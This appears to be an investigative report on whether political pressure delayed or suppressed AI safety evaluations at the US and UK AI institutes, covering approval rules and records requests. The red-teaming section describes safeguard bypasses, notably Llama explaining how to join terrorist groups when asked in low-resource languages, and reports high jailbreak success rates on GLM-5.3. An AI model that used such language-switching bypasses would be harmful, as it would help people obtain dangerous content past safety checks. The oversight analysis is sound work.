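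To judge whether a wait is unusual, the investigator records when work on each published report ended and when the institute released it. The US institute finished its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026 and released it nine days later, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). If a similar assessment were still missing after three months, the investigator would have reason to ask why. Guidance that goes through public comment takes far longer, so it needs to be compared with other guidance of that kind.

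A script can catch deletions by requesting every page on an institute's site each day and storing the text, the response code and the final address. The final address matters because the site may redirect visitors from a deleted page to a general one. The request then succeeds, so a script that records only success or failure would miss the deletion.

An institute's own list of publications is a poor substitute for this record because it may be incomplete. NIST's list of the US institute's outputs up to May 2026 omits the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST published on the same website. An investigator who relied on the list might have wrongly accused NIST of removing the evaluation, which was still publicly available.

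### The red-teaming report that never appeared

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. In September and October 2024, NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an online red-teaming exercise as part of the ARIA pilot. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make three language models give harmful food advice, invent nonsensical travel plans or reveal film and television spoilers.

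The organisers chose testers for a second exercise from the 30 highest scorers. The exercise took place during CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, from 24 to 26 October. Four companies submitted systems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* lists these as Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence. The testers worked in two teams and tried to produce failures in six categories of risk. They also judged how useful NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI (AI 600-1) was for such work.

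The testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama would explain how to join terrorist groups if a tester asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The testers also found some of the categories in NIST's guide too vague to use, so the report contained criticism of NIST as well as the companies.

In *Red Teaming 2*, a post on a Williams College website, one of the testers recalls talking at the exercise to people from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House science office. In a later post, *unofficial publication*, the tester says "the report we wrote" was never published, and adds, "it was January 2025… draw your own conclusions". Because the tester helped write the report, the post is strong evidence that it existed, but it is weak evidence of why it was withheld. The tester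 gives only a date and a hint, and wrote after Wired had published its own story in August 2025.

The Decoder reports that several people familiar with the matter told Wired that officials withheld the findings to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST staff member said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment. An anonymous participant suspected that the reason was political hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction.

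NIST (2025) published the results of the online pilot in November 2025, about 13 months after the testing. When Wired's story came out that August, only ten months had passed since the Arlington exercise and the pilot report was also unpublished, so the delay alone was not suspicious. By December 2026, 25 months had passed since the exercise, and no public version of the Arlington report is known. Slow writing can't explain that delay if the testers had finished the report by January 2025.

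NIST's release of the pilot results also shows that it was willing to publish red-teaming research under President Trump. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, the pilot report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, covers seven applications in scenarios about television spoilers, meal planning and travel. The Arlington testers looked at disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional attachment to AI. This difference suggests that the subject affected whether NIST published the results, but two reports are too few to be sure. One of the four companies may also have objected to a government report on its product's weaknesses.

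A need for secrecy is a less convincing explanation. In October 2025, Kennedy and colleagues presented a paper at the next CAMLIS conference, which they said would discuss the "scientifically significant results" of the Arlington exercise. They probably would not have done so if the government considered the findings too dangerous to release. Oddly, they attributed the exercise to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although they named NIST as their partner in the online round and thanked colleagues there. Perhaps a contract prevented them from naming the sponsor, or NIST no longer wanted its name on the exercise. Their agreement with the government would show which explanation is correct.

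### An order or self-censorship

If, as the sources say, officials wanted to avoid a clash with the *incoming* administration, they must have made the decision before 20 January 2025, while Biden's appointees still ran the Commerce Department. The new administration had no authority over NIST then, and no public account describes an order from Trump's transition team, so anticipatory self-censorship is the best explanation for the original decision.

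The researchers may still have received an order to hold the report. If a NIST manager gave that order for political reasons, it was interference, even if the manager had no instruction from above and was guessing what the next commerce secretary would dislike. Emails from December 2024 and January 2025 would be the most useful evidence, because they could show whether the researchers, a manager or the department first suggested holding it.

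Fear of the incoming administration can't fully explain why the report stayed unreleased, since NIST could have released it at any time after the inauguration. The White House gave it a reason to do so in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan called for similar testing. But the same plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework, and the Arlington exercise had tested systems for disinformation. Staff could have read the plan as a reason to release the report or to withhold it. A new official may have decided to withhold it, or nobody may have wanted to raise the subject again.

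The former staff member's remark about the Biden years weakens the case that the change of government was responsible. Suppose half of such reports never came out under Biden. Even if pressure from the change made it certain that a report would not appear, that outcome would be only twice as likely as without the pressure. An investigator who began with a 0.3 probability of such pressure could then raise it to 0.46 at most. If only one report in ten had failed to appear, the ratio could be as high as 10 and the probability could reach 0.81. The investigator should therefore ask former staff how many similar studies NIST held back before the 2024 election.

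That calculation covers only the effect of the change of government. The staff member's comparison with climate and tobacco research implies that the difficulty under Biden was political too. If so, the report may have been affected by long-standing caution that the election made worse.

If a ministry gives a reason for withholding a report, outsiders have something to check. *CDC blocks release of study on COVID vaccine effectiveness* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that a US health department spokesman confirmed in April 2026 that officials had blocked a CDC study of how well COVID-19 vaccines kept adults out of hospital, citing a dispute about its methods. Outside experts can examine that objection and check whether the CDC had used the same method before. When the Commerce Department withheld the red-teaming report, it gave no reason that outsiders could test in this way.

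### The announcement deleted in May 2026

On 5 May 2026, the US institute announced agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described the agreements as expanded collaborations that would also include other research. Six days later, the link to the announcement showed the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page", and it later redirected to the institute's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

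Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* found no public statement from the three companies and noted that the deletion did not necessarily mean the programme had ended. Transformer still described the removal as unexplained after the June halt.

A website fault is possible but unlikely, because staff normally restore a page when they discover it has vanished by accident. Somebody might have published the announcement before the White House approved it, or a company might have disliked the wording. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* connects the removal to a "knife fight" over AI policy between the Commerce Department, intelligence agencies and officials who favoured the industry. Trump had also abandoned a planned executive order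 on AI at the last minute. If that account is right, the Commerce Department may have deleted its own announcement because it was losing a dispute about who should test AI models.

The deleted text was an announcement rather than a research finding, and copies survive, so the deletion is better evidence of a struggle over the institute's role than of interference with its results. In the announcement, NIST said the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, as Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* noted. The institute had published only a handful, so the figure showed outsiders that most of its evaluations had stayed private well before June.

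### The June 2026 halt

On 9 June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told the US institute to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the directive. The institute would continue to test models and share results within the government. The pause was to last while the administration implemented an executive order Trump had signed the week before.

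That order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly proposed 90 days. The order also set up a secret testing process, which Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, described in a letter to the White House. The treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency were to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' cyber abilities. They would also decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

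None of the three officials works for the Commerce Department. According to Gizmodo, some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing. The *Journal* described the order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Cairncross therefore had a bureaucratic reason, as well as a security reason, to limit the institute's public role.

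The security reason was a growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is plausible for some results, since a report that explained how a model broke into a particular kind of network could help criminals copy the attack. But the institute could leave out such details and still publish overall scores, as it had done before. The administration never made the security argument in public. The White House told the *Journal* only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

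Once the new classified process makes cyber tests of the most capable models secret by default, the absence of a public cyber report is much weaker evidence of interference. But Budd's description of the process covers only cyber abilities, so it would not explain missing reports on other subjects.

A secret result is also harder for outside experts to correct. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same objection applies to an evaluator's conclusions, since even an honest evaluator can use a poor test.

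### Who was behind the halt

The reported order came from the White House, not the Commerce Department. Cairncross is a White House official. Budd addressed his objection to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and only copied Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Budd's choice of addressees does not independently confirm who gave the order, because his letter cites the *Journal* for the news of the halt.

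The division between the White House and the Commerce Department may have been less clear than it looks. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already one of its managers, with Lutnick's consent, when he helped order the halt in June. The source was a senior Commerce official, who had a reason to describe a loss of control as an invitation. Even if Lutnick did invite them, nobody has reported that he asked for the halt.

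The halt is therefore poor evidence that the Commerce Department suppresses bad news because of its economic mission. In May the department had been publicising the institute's work. An investigator who attributed the halt to the department would be blaming the wrong part of government.

Budd's objection is more informative than one from the opposition would have been, because he belongs to the president's party and shared many of the administration's aims. He agreed with efforts to secure critical infrastructure and wanted the NSA and the institute to work together, but his letter asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that reports on DeepSeek's security flaws help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier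 AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) made the letter public on 30 June.

### What came out after the halt

Less than three weeks later, the institute published another assessment of a Chinese model. The table lists its known model assessments, guidance and partner benchmarks from 9 June to early December 2026.

| Date | Output | Kind | Released by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | GLM-5.2 | Assessment of a Chinese model | US institute |
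| 23 July | Kimi K3 | Assessment of a Chinese model's cyber abilities | US and UK institutes |
| 17 September | GLM-5.3 | Assessment of a Chinese model's cyber abilities | US institute |
| 28 October | DualChem | Test of risks in chemistry | Scale AI, the institute's partner |
| 24 November | Evaluating uplift | Draft guidance | US institute |

The Associated Press's claim, in a November story for ABC News, that the institute had stopped publishing is too broad. NIST had already listed the institute's September assessment of GLM-5.3 among its news items, and *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had cited it. In August, Khanna (2026) made the narrower complaint that results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models were "no longer being published".

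FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as a tool to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. DualChem is a weaker example of continued openness because the company Scale AI published it, which shows that a partner could still publish but not that the institute could. The uplift draft explains how to run tests and does not assess any company's model.

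The publications on Chinese models were not unusually slow either. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared 31 days after the model's release, the one on Kimi K3 after 7 days, and the one on GLM-5.3 after 34. If officials required an extra round of approval for these reports, it did not cause a long delay. The institute could not have published the GLM-5.2 assessment much earlier, because Z.ai released the model on 16 June and the institute finished its tests on 8 July. The assessment's publication three weeks after Budd's letter is therefore only weak evidence that the letter changed somebody's mind.

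Several explanations could reconcile the reported halt with these publications. Officials may have limited the halt to American models from the start, or made exceptions for Chinese ones. They may have quietly ended it by mid-July. The *Journal*'s sources may also have described a narrower instruction than its readers understood. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without the text of the directive.

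The published reports are evidence against a strict security rule. In the July assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI wrote that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks without human help, and they reported how far leading American models got in the same simulated attack. If the administration mainly worried that public reports would direct criminals to useful tools, it should have been most reluctant to publish on models that anyone can download. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

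Supporters of the halt reasonably reply that criminals could already download the Chinese models, so a public warning mostly helped defenders. They add that a report on an unreleased American model might reveal a new attack before anyone had prepared for it. This justifies some difference in treatment, but it would not justify withholding a report on an American model that had been on sale for months.

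### Testing for selective release

Officials may have published findings on Chinese models while suppressing those on American ones. To test this suspicion, an investigator has to compare the two groups of models and then check whether the difference between them grew after the halt. The table counts the US institute's known public evaluations by the country of the main model tested.

| Period | American models | Chinese models |
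|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| June 2025 to the halt | 0 | 3 |
| From the halt to early December 2026 | 0 | 3 |

The June 2026 halt can't have caused this pattern, which was in place a year earlier. NIST's list shows that the two evaluations of American models were joint tests with the UK institute, published under the US institute's old name. After the commerce secretary renamed the institute in June 2025, every evaluation in the count was of a Chinese model.

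Fisher's exact test gives some idea of how surprising the earlier change is. If 2 of 8 evaluations concern American models and their timing is random, the chance that both come before the renaming is 1 ÷ C(8,2) = 1/28, or about 0.04. As with the missing tests of party narratives, the pattern prompted the test, so the figure deserves caution. The same test finds no change between the second and third periods.

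The simplest explanation for the change in 2025 is that Lutnick and the White House had both openly told the institute to examine foreign models.

After the renaming, the institute published some results on American models, but mainly for comparison. NIST judged GLM-5.2 to be similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. Both American models were already several months old. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment does not name the most capable American models and gives only their group average, which was 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack. The developers had let the institutes test these models with some safeguards switched off, so those results do not show how well the public versions resist misuse.

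The imbalance may also arise because the institute needs a company's consent for early access to American models but not to test Chinese open-weight ones. American open-weight models such as Llama are a good test of this explanation, because the institute can test them without consent too. If it never makes one of them the main subject of a public report, access cannot be the reason for the imbalance, though the published remit still could be.

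The UK institute depends on the same companies, and its experience suggests that they do not always object to publicity. AI companies issue "system cards" or "model cards", which describe how they and others tested a new model. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute, but none discovered by the US institute. The US institute may have found nothing new, reported too late or asked the companies to keep its findings private. An investigator could ask the companies which of these happened.

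The UK institute also continued to publish cyber results for closed models during the American halt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models, and it must have appeared after the halt began because it covers GLM-5.2, released in mid-June. Britain faces similar risks from AI-assisted hacking, so its decision to publish weakens the argument that security required complete silence. Still, the post is about general trends, and AISI could have published it while keeping the most dangerous results secret.

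A better test is to compare the release rates for evaluations of American and Chinese models, using the 40 or more evaluations that the institute had completed by May 2026. Suppose it had completed exactly 40, with 32 of American models and 8 of Chinese ones. With two American and three Chinese evaluations published, the release rates would be about 6 percent and 38 percent. If the institute had instead completed 20 evaluations for each country, the rates would be 10 and 15 percent, which hardly differ. These rates are rough because one published report can combine several evaluations.

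The actual breakdown is not public, but the Commerce Department could release the number of completed evaluations by country and quarter without naming a model or revealing a weakness. If it also released how many of those evaluations researchers had submitted for publication, readers could tell blocked reports from tests that were never meant to be published.

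## Who approves publication, and how to find out

Several people have to approve a government report before publication, and written rules identify most of them. An investigator can use those rules to list who had the power to hold a report back and which records their decisions should have left.

People outside the official approval chain can also stop a report. The US rules described here give the national cyber director no role in approving publications, but he reportedly helped order the June 2026 halt.

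### The approval chain at the US institute

NIST's Editorial Review Board must approve a research paper by NIST staff before the authors send it to a publisher. According to NIST, five people usually read the paper: the author's group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a member of the board. They check its technical quality, writing and compliance with NIST policy. The board's chair then makes a quick final check and approves it. The Commerce Department doesn't carry out any of these steps.

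The Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, sets out its rules in *Public Communications* (2008), also known as DAO 219-1. Under this order, a paper on basic or applied research is a "fundamental research communication". It needs approval from the head of NIST or someone the head appoints, who may not refuse because of what the research implies for policy, budgets or management.

A news release about the same research is an "official communication", and the department has much more control over it. Its Office of Public Affairs, part of the commerce secretary's office, decides on national releases. Press officers may help with style and presentation but may not change the substance of the science.

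| Output | Who must approve it | May they refuse on policy grounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | The head of NIST or a delegate, after NIST's own review | No |
| National news release | The head of NIST or a delegate, and the department's press office | The order does not forbid it |
| Official talk to an industry group | The head of NIST or a delegate, plus a press office if the subject is controversial | The order does not forbid it |
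| Work-related article written in the author's own time | Nobody, but managers may review it for up to 14 days | No |

An AI evaluation can easily lose the protection that research papers have, either by including proprietary or classified information or by also dealing with policy. An evaluation of an unreleased American model would often contain a company's confidential information, while an evaluation of a Chinese model that anyone can download need not. The rules may therefore make it easier to publish on Chinese models, even if nobody in the department prefers those reports. But a sentence advising federal agencies to avoid a Chinese model could turn that report into an official communication.

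The author's immediate supervisor decides which category applies and consults senior managers if the answer isn't obvious. An author who disagrees can appeal in writing, ultimately to the deputy commerce secretary. A department could therefore gain more control over a report by having a supervisor classify it differently, without openly breaking the rule against policy-based refusals.

It is unclear whether the US institute's evaluations go through the Editorial Review Board. Under NIST's editorial rules, the agency "does not evaluate commercial products" except under a formal agreement, and authors should avoid product names. Yet the institute has published evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2, which are named commercial products, and no agreement with either developer is public. The institute may have an exception, an agreement with another agency may satisfy the rule, or web reports may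 follow a different process. An investigator should ask which explanation is correct, because the answer determines whose emails to request.

### What Commerce removed from its integrity order

A scientific integrity policy sets out a department's rules for honest research. The Commerce Department's policy began as a 2011 memorandum, according to NOAA's *SIC Department of Commerce and Other Policies*. The department issued a much fuller order, DAO 216-23, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump's second inauguration, and revised it on 19 August 2026.

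NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* compared the two versions and found that the department had removed several protections.

| Subject | January 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political suppression | Findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes" | No such wording |
| Interference without scientific justification | Banned | No such wording |
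| "Protection from inappropriate influence" | A hallmark of scientific integrity | No such wording |
| Independent review of methods and facilities | Required "as appropriate" | No such wording |
| Integrity officers | One in each bureau | One for the department; bureaus may have their own |

The ban on political interference stopped operating long before the department deleted it. In a plan dated 22 August 2025, the Department of Commerce (2025) reported that it had "paused" the January order while it wrote a replacement. The ban was therefore in effect for about seven months at most, and it was not in effect when officials halted the US institute's reports in June 2026. Comparing the institute's output before and after August 2026 therefore won't measure the effect of losing the ban.

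In the same plan, the department objected to the January order's requirement for an integrity officer in every bureau and to its rules on diversity in hiring and data. It did not mention the ban on political interference, so the deletion went further than the department's stated reasons required.

AI testing probably did not motivate the revision. The day before, the Census Bureau, which is also part of Commerce, published an unsigned report about voting by non-citizens. NPR linked the team behind it to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. Robert Santos, a former director of the bureau, told NPR it was "entirely possible" that the department changed the policy to fit what it had just done. But the department had been planning a new order for a year, so the timing could be a coincidence. The department did not respond to NPR's questions. In October the Office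 of Senator Wyden (2026) published a letter asking the commerce secretary what internal review had prompted the change. Wyden named NIST among the agencies whose work was at risk.

The Department of Commerce included the revision in *Updates*, its dated list of new and revised orders, although NPR called the revision unannounced. The list also includes a new order on "gold standard science", DAO 216-27, with the same date. Anyone who wants to show that the department has no ban left should check that order too. An investigator can save a copy of the list every week.

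### What the August 2026 order still prohibits

Commerce's revised order, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), bans fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. It also bans violations of scientific integrity, which it defines as adherence to professional practice, ethical behaviour, honesty, objectivity and transparency. The order applies to political appointees as well as scientists.

These rules cover altered results better than softened wording or delayed publication. An official who deletes a failed safety test from a report's results has probably committed falsification, which includes "changing or omitting data or results" so that the research record is inaccurate. An official who changes "substantial help" to "some assistance" may have broken the requirement of objectivity, but could call it a difference of opinion. If an official holds back a finished report until a company has sold its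 shares, no published record is inaccurate. A complainant could argue that the delay was not transparent, but the order no longer lists suppression or delay as an offence.

DAO 219-1 still forbids policy-based refusals, because the August order expressly leaves the older order's requirements unchanged. A NIST manager who blocks a research paper because the White House would dislike its policy implications breaks a written rule.

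NIST investigates its own cases because the August order has bureaus with their own complaints procedures do so. Twice a year, it must send confidential reports on these cases to the department's scientific integrity officer. The commerce secretary chooses a senior employee for that role, who reports to the deputy secretary. If the secretary chooses nobody, the deputy secretary or a delegate does the job.

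In bureaus without their own procedure, the department's officer has 14 days to decide whether a complaint deserves investigation. The officer then picks a committee of five employees: a senior manager as chair, a lawyer and three subject experts. The committee has 120 days to investigate and another 30 to report, and the officer then has seven days to decide. A case could take almost six months, by which time a report on an AI model would be largely out of date.

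Complaints about people who work directly under the secretary or deputy secretary go to the inspector general, the department's internal watchdog. The order gives no separate route for complaints about the secretary. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users told NPR that the new structure leaves "lots of opportunities to put pressure on staff".

### Whether NIST kept its own protections

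NIST's own order was at least as strong as the one Commerce weakened. NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) bans political interference in the design, conduct, evaluation and reporting of research. It requires clearance procedures to "expressly forbid censorship, unreasonable delay, and suppression". Under the order, political appointees have a legitimate role in setting research priorities but should not use it to suppress findings. NIST edited the order on 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump's inauguration, to comply with a presidential order on gender, but kept the ban on political interference.

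NIST's 2024 order may no longer be in force. In May 2025, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* restored the scientific integrity policies of Trump's first administration. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025), agencies were to revive the policies they had on 19 January 2021. For NIST, that would apparently mean its 2019 order, which applied to federal employees and associates "engaged in scientific activities". The 2024 order names political appointees and covers managers who use science in decisions. Under the 2019 wording, an appointee who blocked a report could claim not to be engaged in scientific activities.

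NIST was revising its rules in August 2025, according to the Commerce Department's plan. In July 2026, NIST's website still had a policy that research should be free from "personal, political or social allegiances" not essential to science. This policy is broad but doesn't mention delay. Under the August 2026 order, NIST may keep its own rules if they don't conflict with the department's, and a ban on political interference would not obviously conflict. However, the department's integrity officer is responsible for checking that the two sets of rules match.

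NIST had strong written protections in January 2025, but public records do not show which of them remain. An investigator could find out by asking NIST for every version of Order 5101.00 since January 2021 and the dates each was in force.

NIST's procedure also has a structural weakness. Under the 2024 order, complaints about the NIST director's office go to the Commerce Department's integrity officer or an outside organisation. If the director held back a report to please the department, the department's own officer could handle the complaint.

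### Approval at the UK institute

The UK institute has not published an account of its review process, as NIST has. Its staff are civil servants, so the Civil Service Management Code requires them to get clearance before publishing material that draws on official information or experience. The Civil Service Code bars them from knowingly misleading ministers, Parliament or others, and from ignoring inconvenient facts when they give advice. A civil servant who thinks someone has ordered a breach of that code can complain within the department and then to the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator.

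These rules require someone to clear a publication but don't specify whether that person is a team leader, the director or a minister. No public document shows a minister approving, changing or blocking the institute's research. That is only weak evidence that it never happened, because such decisions can be made by phone and British departments rarely publish internal emails. Ministers do take part in announcements. The February 2025 press release about the new name quoted Kyle, but a minister who approves a press release hasn't necessarily approved the research.

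Government Social Research, the civil service's network of social researchers, has a more specific publication protocol. Departments should publish social research promptly, normally within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version, and in a way that promotes public trust. The protocol would not cover most of the institute's work, such as hacking tests, because that work is not social research. The institute's experiments on persuasion and emotional reliance look much more like social research. Neither DSIT nor the institute is known to have said whether the protocol applies to them.

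The 12-week limit is still a useful standard for studies of that kind, but a missed deadline does not prove political interference. In *Missing Evidence* (2016), an inquiry for the charity Sense about Science, the retired judge Stephen Sedley found that many departments could not list the research they had commissioned. Elections are another ordinary cause of delay. Civil servants avoid most new announcements during a campaign, so a report due in June 2024, just before the July general election, might have been delayed for reasons unrelated to its findings.

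### Who delayed the committee's meeting

The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee waited from July to September 2026 for the UK institute to answer its request to meet. Byrne wrote that the committee needed the meeting to finish an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. The institute had finally offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away.

The public evidence does not show who caused the delay. Byrne addressed the complaint to the institute and copied it to the AI minister, but did not accuse the minister of blocking the meeting. A minister could still have been involved, because under the Osmotherly Rules, the government's guidance on select committees, officials give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their direction.

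That summer's reorganisation is at least as good an explanation. The committee mainly oversees the business department, which was not the institute's new parent, so staff may have been unsure who should answer. Parliamentary recess dates are public, so offering a date in the recess could have been either carelessness or avoidance.

The emails from July to September could show whether the department caused the delay. It did if the institute drafted an acceptance in July and the minister's office held it for six weeks, but not if the request never left the institute's inbox.

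### How investigators proved interference over Hurricane Dorian

The Commerce Department, the US institute's parent, was at the centre of a well-documented case of political interference in government science. On 1 September 2019, President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states Hurricane Dorian would probably hit. About 20 minutes later, the National Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, tweeted that the state would see no impacts. The weather service is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a Commerce Department agency.

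On 6 September, NOAA issued an unsigned statement criticising its own forecasters. The agency claimed that the Birmingham office's tweet was worded "in absolute terms that were inconsistent with probabilities" in the best forecasts. The hurricane had missed Alabama, as the office had predicted.

The Commerce Department's inspector general investigated and reported in 2020. The motive for the statement came from an email sent the day before. Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, wrote to Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, that the weather service seemed to have contradicted the president on purpose, and added, "He wants either a correction or an explanation or both."

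That email proves that the White House wanted a correction, but not that it got one improperly. Scientists might have reviewed the forecasts and honestly concluded that the tweet was too definite. The inspector general found from interviews and other records that Ross's senior staff had led the drafting of the statement. The inspector general concluded that the department ran a flawed process that gave NOAA too little say, then required the agency to issue a statement that did not serve its interests.

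A separate panel from the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises government, found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its communications director, Julie Roberts, had violated NOAA's scientific integrity policy. One reason was that the Birmingham forecasters had no chance to contribute to a statement about their own work. The panel was applying NOAA's policy, so it made no findings of misconduct against the Commerce officials who had led the drafting.

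Journalists also obtained emails under the Freedom of Information Act. In one, Jacobs told a worried NOAA scientist, "You have no idea how hard I'm fighting to keep politics out of science." On its own, this is ambiguous, because Jacobs may have been resisting the department, or may have given in and wanted staff to think he had resisted. The email became useful once investigators could compare it with the order of events.

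In July 2020, the inspector general complained that the Commerce Department had delayed publication of the inquiry's full report by claiming that it contained privileged material without identifying the passages.

Someone investigating an AI institute would need the same three things: a record of what the scientists originally concluded, a message showing what someone above them wanted, and dated drafts connecting the two. In the Dorian case, the original conclusion was easy to find because the forecasters had tweeted it. When an institute tests an unreleased AI model, the original conclusion may exist only in an internal draft.

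### Asking the scientists

In 2013 the polling company Environics surveyed Canadian federal scientists for their union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, which published the results as *The Big Chill*. Of the 15,398 scientists invited, 4,069 (about 26 percent) replied.

Of those who replied, 24 percent said someone had directly asked them to exclude or alter information in a government document for non-scientific reasons. Thirty-seven percent said they had been prevented from answering questions from the public or the media in the previous five years, and 90 percent felt they could not speak freely to the media about their work.

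Because the response rate was low, the true share could be anywhere from about 6 percent, if none of the scientists who didn't respond had received such a request to alter information, to about 80 percent, if all of them had. Both extremes are unlikely, but scientists with a grievance had more reason to answer, and the union had its own dispute with the government.

A repeat survey is more informative because some of these biases stay roughly the same. The union asked again in 2017, after a new government had relaxed the rules on talking to the media, and the share who felt unable to speak freely had fallen to 53 percent. The drop suggests the previous government's rules caused much of the problem, though more than half the respondents still felt constrained under a government that had promised openness.

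NIST has designed a survey to study how a recent change to publication review affected staff. Fung, Hall and colleagues describe the method in *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy*. In 2025, the Commerce Department planned to open the survey to all NIST staff once the new policy had been in place for a year. An outsider should ask for the results, including any written comments about delay. A survey about the efficiency of peer review may not include questions about politics, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that there was no political interference.

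### A report whose authors control the content

The International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, provides an example of a written guarantee of independence. Its second edition, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts, states that its independent authors had "full discretion over its content". Governments nominated an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The UK institute, which provides the secretariat, belongs to a government department that has agreed not to control the report.

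Neither institute includes a comparable statement in its evaluations. The guarantee would be harder to give for evaluations than for the International AI Safety Report, which mostly reviews published research. The report doesn't depend on a company's permission to test an unreleased model, and it involves less confidential information.

Who employs the authors matters more than how the guarantee is worded. If an official rewrote a chapter, dozens of academics who don't work for the British government could say so publicly without risking their careers. A civil servant with the same written guarantee would still depend on the department for pay and promotion. Even with the guarantee, governments still have some influence, since they commissioned the report and decided it should cover general-purpose AI.

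### What to request

Freedom of information laws in both countries let anyone ask a public body for its records. A request works best when it names one report, a range of dates and the offices whose files the body should search. For an AI evaluation, an investigator could ask for:

- the dates on which the authors submitted the report, each reviewer approved it and the institute released it
- every draft sent outside the research team, with tracked changes and comments
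- emails about clearance between the institute, its parent department's press office and the minister's or secretary's office
- any decision about whether the report was research or an official communication, and any written appeal against it
- a list of reports submitted for approval but never released, with titles removed if necessary

The dates should come first because facts are harder to withhold than opinions. NIST reviews manuscripts in an electronic system that shows who is reviewing each one and what stage it has reached. The Commerce Department's plan mentions analysing that system's data "to find slow points", so NIST can probably extract the dates easily.

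NIST prints the board's approval date in its technical reports. *NIST Scientific Integrity Program* (Andrews and Zwolak, 2024), for example, gives its approval date as 20 March 2024. An investigator can compare approval and release dates across other reports to learn how long publication normally takes after approval. NIST also has a procedure for revising, withdrawing and publishing successive versions of these reports (NIST, 2020), which helps identify which drafts to request.

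DAO 219-1 should have produced useful records too. An employee whose research paper is refused has 45 days to appeal in writing, and managers must give the reason within two business days if the employee asks. A written reason given at the time is much better evidence than a press officer's explanation a year later.

Both countries' laws set a basic deadline of 20 working days, but difficult requests often take far longer. The laws also let governments refuse to release much of what an investigator would most like to see.

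| Reason for refusal | US Freedom of Information Act | UK Freedom of Information Act |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Exemption 1 | Sections 23 and 24 |
| Internal advice and drafts | Exemption 5 | Sections 35 and 36 |
| Companies' confidential information | Exemption 4 | Sections 41 and 43 |
| Unfinished research or planned publication | No separate exemption | Sections 22 and 22A |
| Personal details | Exemption 6 | Section 40 |

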